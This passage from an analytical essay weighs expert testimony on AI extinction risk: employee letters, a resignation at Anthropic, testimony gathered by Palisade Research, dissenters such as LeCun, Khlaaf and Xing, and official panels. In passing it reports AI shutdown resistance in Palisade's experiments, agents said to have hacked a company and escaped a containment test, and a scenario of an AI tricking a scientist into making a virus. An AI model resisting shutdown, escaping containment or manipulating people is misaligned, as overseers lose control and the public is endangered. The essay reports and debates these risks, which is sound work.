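A law worded like this would also give each side a strong reason to dispute who counts as a scientist. Companies that wanted to build superintelligence would want their own researchers counted, and their opponents would call those researchers biased. Gieryn described this kind of dispute. The ban would remain in force while the dispute lasted, so vague wording favours people who want a ban. Medicines regulators avoid much of this trouble by naming the body that decides and describing the trials it expects to see. Anyone drafting a real ban would need to do something similar.

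### Warnings from inside AI companies

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has a much more select list of signatories. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development across the industry. They worried that once AI systems do AI research, progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

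The text doesn't mention extinction, so the 1,171 signers can't be counted as employees who fear it. Their personal comments vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Laura Weidinger of Google was concerned about governance and the public interest as well as safety.

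The organisers did not give the total number of employees at these companies, though the companies know it, so readers cannot tell what share signed. Not every employee is a researcher, and the first 20 names on the site include Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Nine of those 20 had also signed the 2023 statement, among them Schulman, Olah and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, so adding the two lists would count many people twice. The newcomers include Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, the company whose leaders had not signed in 2023.

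In September 2026 several laboratory researchers went much further. Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because its work was too dangerous, and his colleague Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Later that month Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the experiments on shutdown resistance, released video testimony from current and former employees. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

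Hubinger, Christiano, Nanda and Geoffrey Irving, who all took part in the videos, had already signed the 2023 statement. So the participants were largely the same people stating an old concern more specifically, and they should not count as new supporters of it.

Employees do have evidence that outsiders lack, because they see models before release and hear about failures that companies don't publish. A dispute in November 2026 shows that such evidence is valuable but hard to use. Mother Jones reports that four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was already going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary. OpenAI then published richer data of its own and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Insiders at the two companies may both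 be right about what they see, but readers can't check the figure for Anthropic.

Financial interest could bias employees in either direction. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If the same pattern holds for AI, we should expect people who work for AI companies to play down the danger, and should take their warnings more seriously. But a drug company gains nothing by saying its drug is dangerous, whereas a claim that AI could overpower humanity also advertises how powerful AI is. TVW reports that some sceptics think talk of doomsday could lead to rules that favour the largest companies over smaller rivals. And people on safety teams have jobs partly because their employers take the risk seriously.

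The employees in Palisade's videos said that their fears were sincere and not marketing, and that their companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Irving accused AI companies of exaggerating how far competition prevents them from slowing down on their own. These criticisms would be poor advertising for the companies. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence because a company selling shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can identify.

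How much a person gives up to make a warning is a better guide to their sincerity. Coxon resigned from his job, while an Anthropic employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, which takes little courage. Neither a resignation nor a signature shows that the person is right.

Selection bias is a bigger problem than money. Palisade was collecting testimony from people who were worried, and researchers who thought the danger remote had no reason to appear in a video. Many of the people giving warnings also know each other well. Mother Jones mentions that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who has also given warnings, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. The magazine adds that even in this circle, most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years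 away than a few months.

### Technically qualified dissenters

Other people with the same technical qualifications reject these warnings. LeCun told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because people will get nearly all their information through AI, and one or two companies that controlled it would control what everyone reads. Some proposed remedies for extinction risk, such as restricting who may build powerful systems, would increase this centralization. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists his estimate of extinction risk as 0%, but he does not claim that it is exactly zero. According to Axios, he thinks that any figure is a wild guess but that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. LeCun has an interest too, as the founder of an AI company.

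Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the form of the argument, saying in a CNN report carried by Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable or they resemble religious ones. She also doubts that AI could seize nuclear weapons, because nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet and their builders work to much stricter standards than ordinary software companies. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, got in on a USB drive.

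Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the scenario in which AI designs a plague. He compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, because the sequence, temperature and order of assembly must all be right, and one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. If this were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too. He adds that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, yet attacks are rare because governments control the materials. Before legislators act, he wants a chain of physical evidence leading from present systems to the disaster.

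Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a former MIRI employee, replied that an AI system would not need to make the virus itself. Scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, and a much cleverer system might trick one of them into making it. Khlaaf's example of Stuxnet fits his reply as well as her argument, because the worm got past the barrier only when a person carried it.

Soares answered that the details hardly matter, since a system that had improved itself far beyond human ability would find methods nobody has imagined. This argument has some merit, since a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will beat her without predicting any of the moves. But she knows this because grandmasters have beaten beginners many thousands of times, and there is no such record for superintelligence. Soares's answer therefore depends on the claim that Khlaaf says nobody can test.

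Khlaaf and Xing mostly discuss the later steps of Carlsmith's argument, where a dangerous system has to do enormous damage in the physical world. Xing's training in microbiology is at least as relevant to those steps as his chair in machine learning. Herbert Lin, who studies nuclear and cyber security at Stanford, told CNN that very few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons. He meant the people giving the warnings, but his remark applies equally to machine-learning researchers who are sure that the safeguards will hold.

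Naming three or four dissenters also doesn't show what share of researchers agree with them. It does show that some informed people disagree, just as the 2023 list shows that some are concerned. Roman Yampolskiy, an associate professor of computer science whom the Center for AI Safety classed as an AI scientist, is at the opposite extreme from LeCun and puts the probability of doom at 99.99%.

### Official expert panels

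Governments have tried to get past competing lists of signatories by appointing expert panels. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts help to prepare. More than 30 countries, and bodies such as the United Nations and the European Union, nominate members of its advisory panel. The senior advisers who contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, included Hinton and Russell, but also Dietterich, who later refused to answer AI Impacts' questions, and Narayanan, who thinks that nobody can estimate the risk. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson were also senior advisers, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not.

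The 2025 edition describes the range of expert opinion about loss of control instead of averaging it into one probability. Some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This tells a reader less than a survey would about how many people hold each view, but it gives no median that could be mistaken for a consensus.

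The panel could agree on more about present systems. Axios reports that the 2026 edition found them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Agreement is easier here because researchers can test present systems, but such a finding can go out of date quickly. The edition came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents hacked into another company. Humanity was nowhere near losing control in that attack, but the agents did escape from a test meant to contain them.

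The United Nations General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Secretary-General recommends its 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may come from the same country or institution, and the Secretary-General must consider the balance of regions and sexes as well as expertise. The members' fields include machine learning, cybersecurity, public health and human rights.

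Under those rules the UN panel can't mirror the opinions of AI researchers, a large share of whom work in the United States and China, and it was never meant to. Its job is to summarise for governments the research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and a public-health specialist may be as useful for that as another expert on neural networks. A philosopher of AI could qualify for a seat whether or not they count as an AI researcher.
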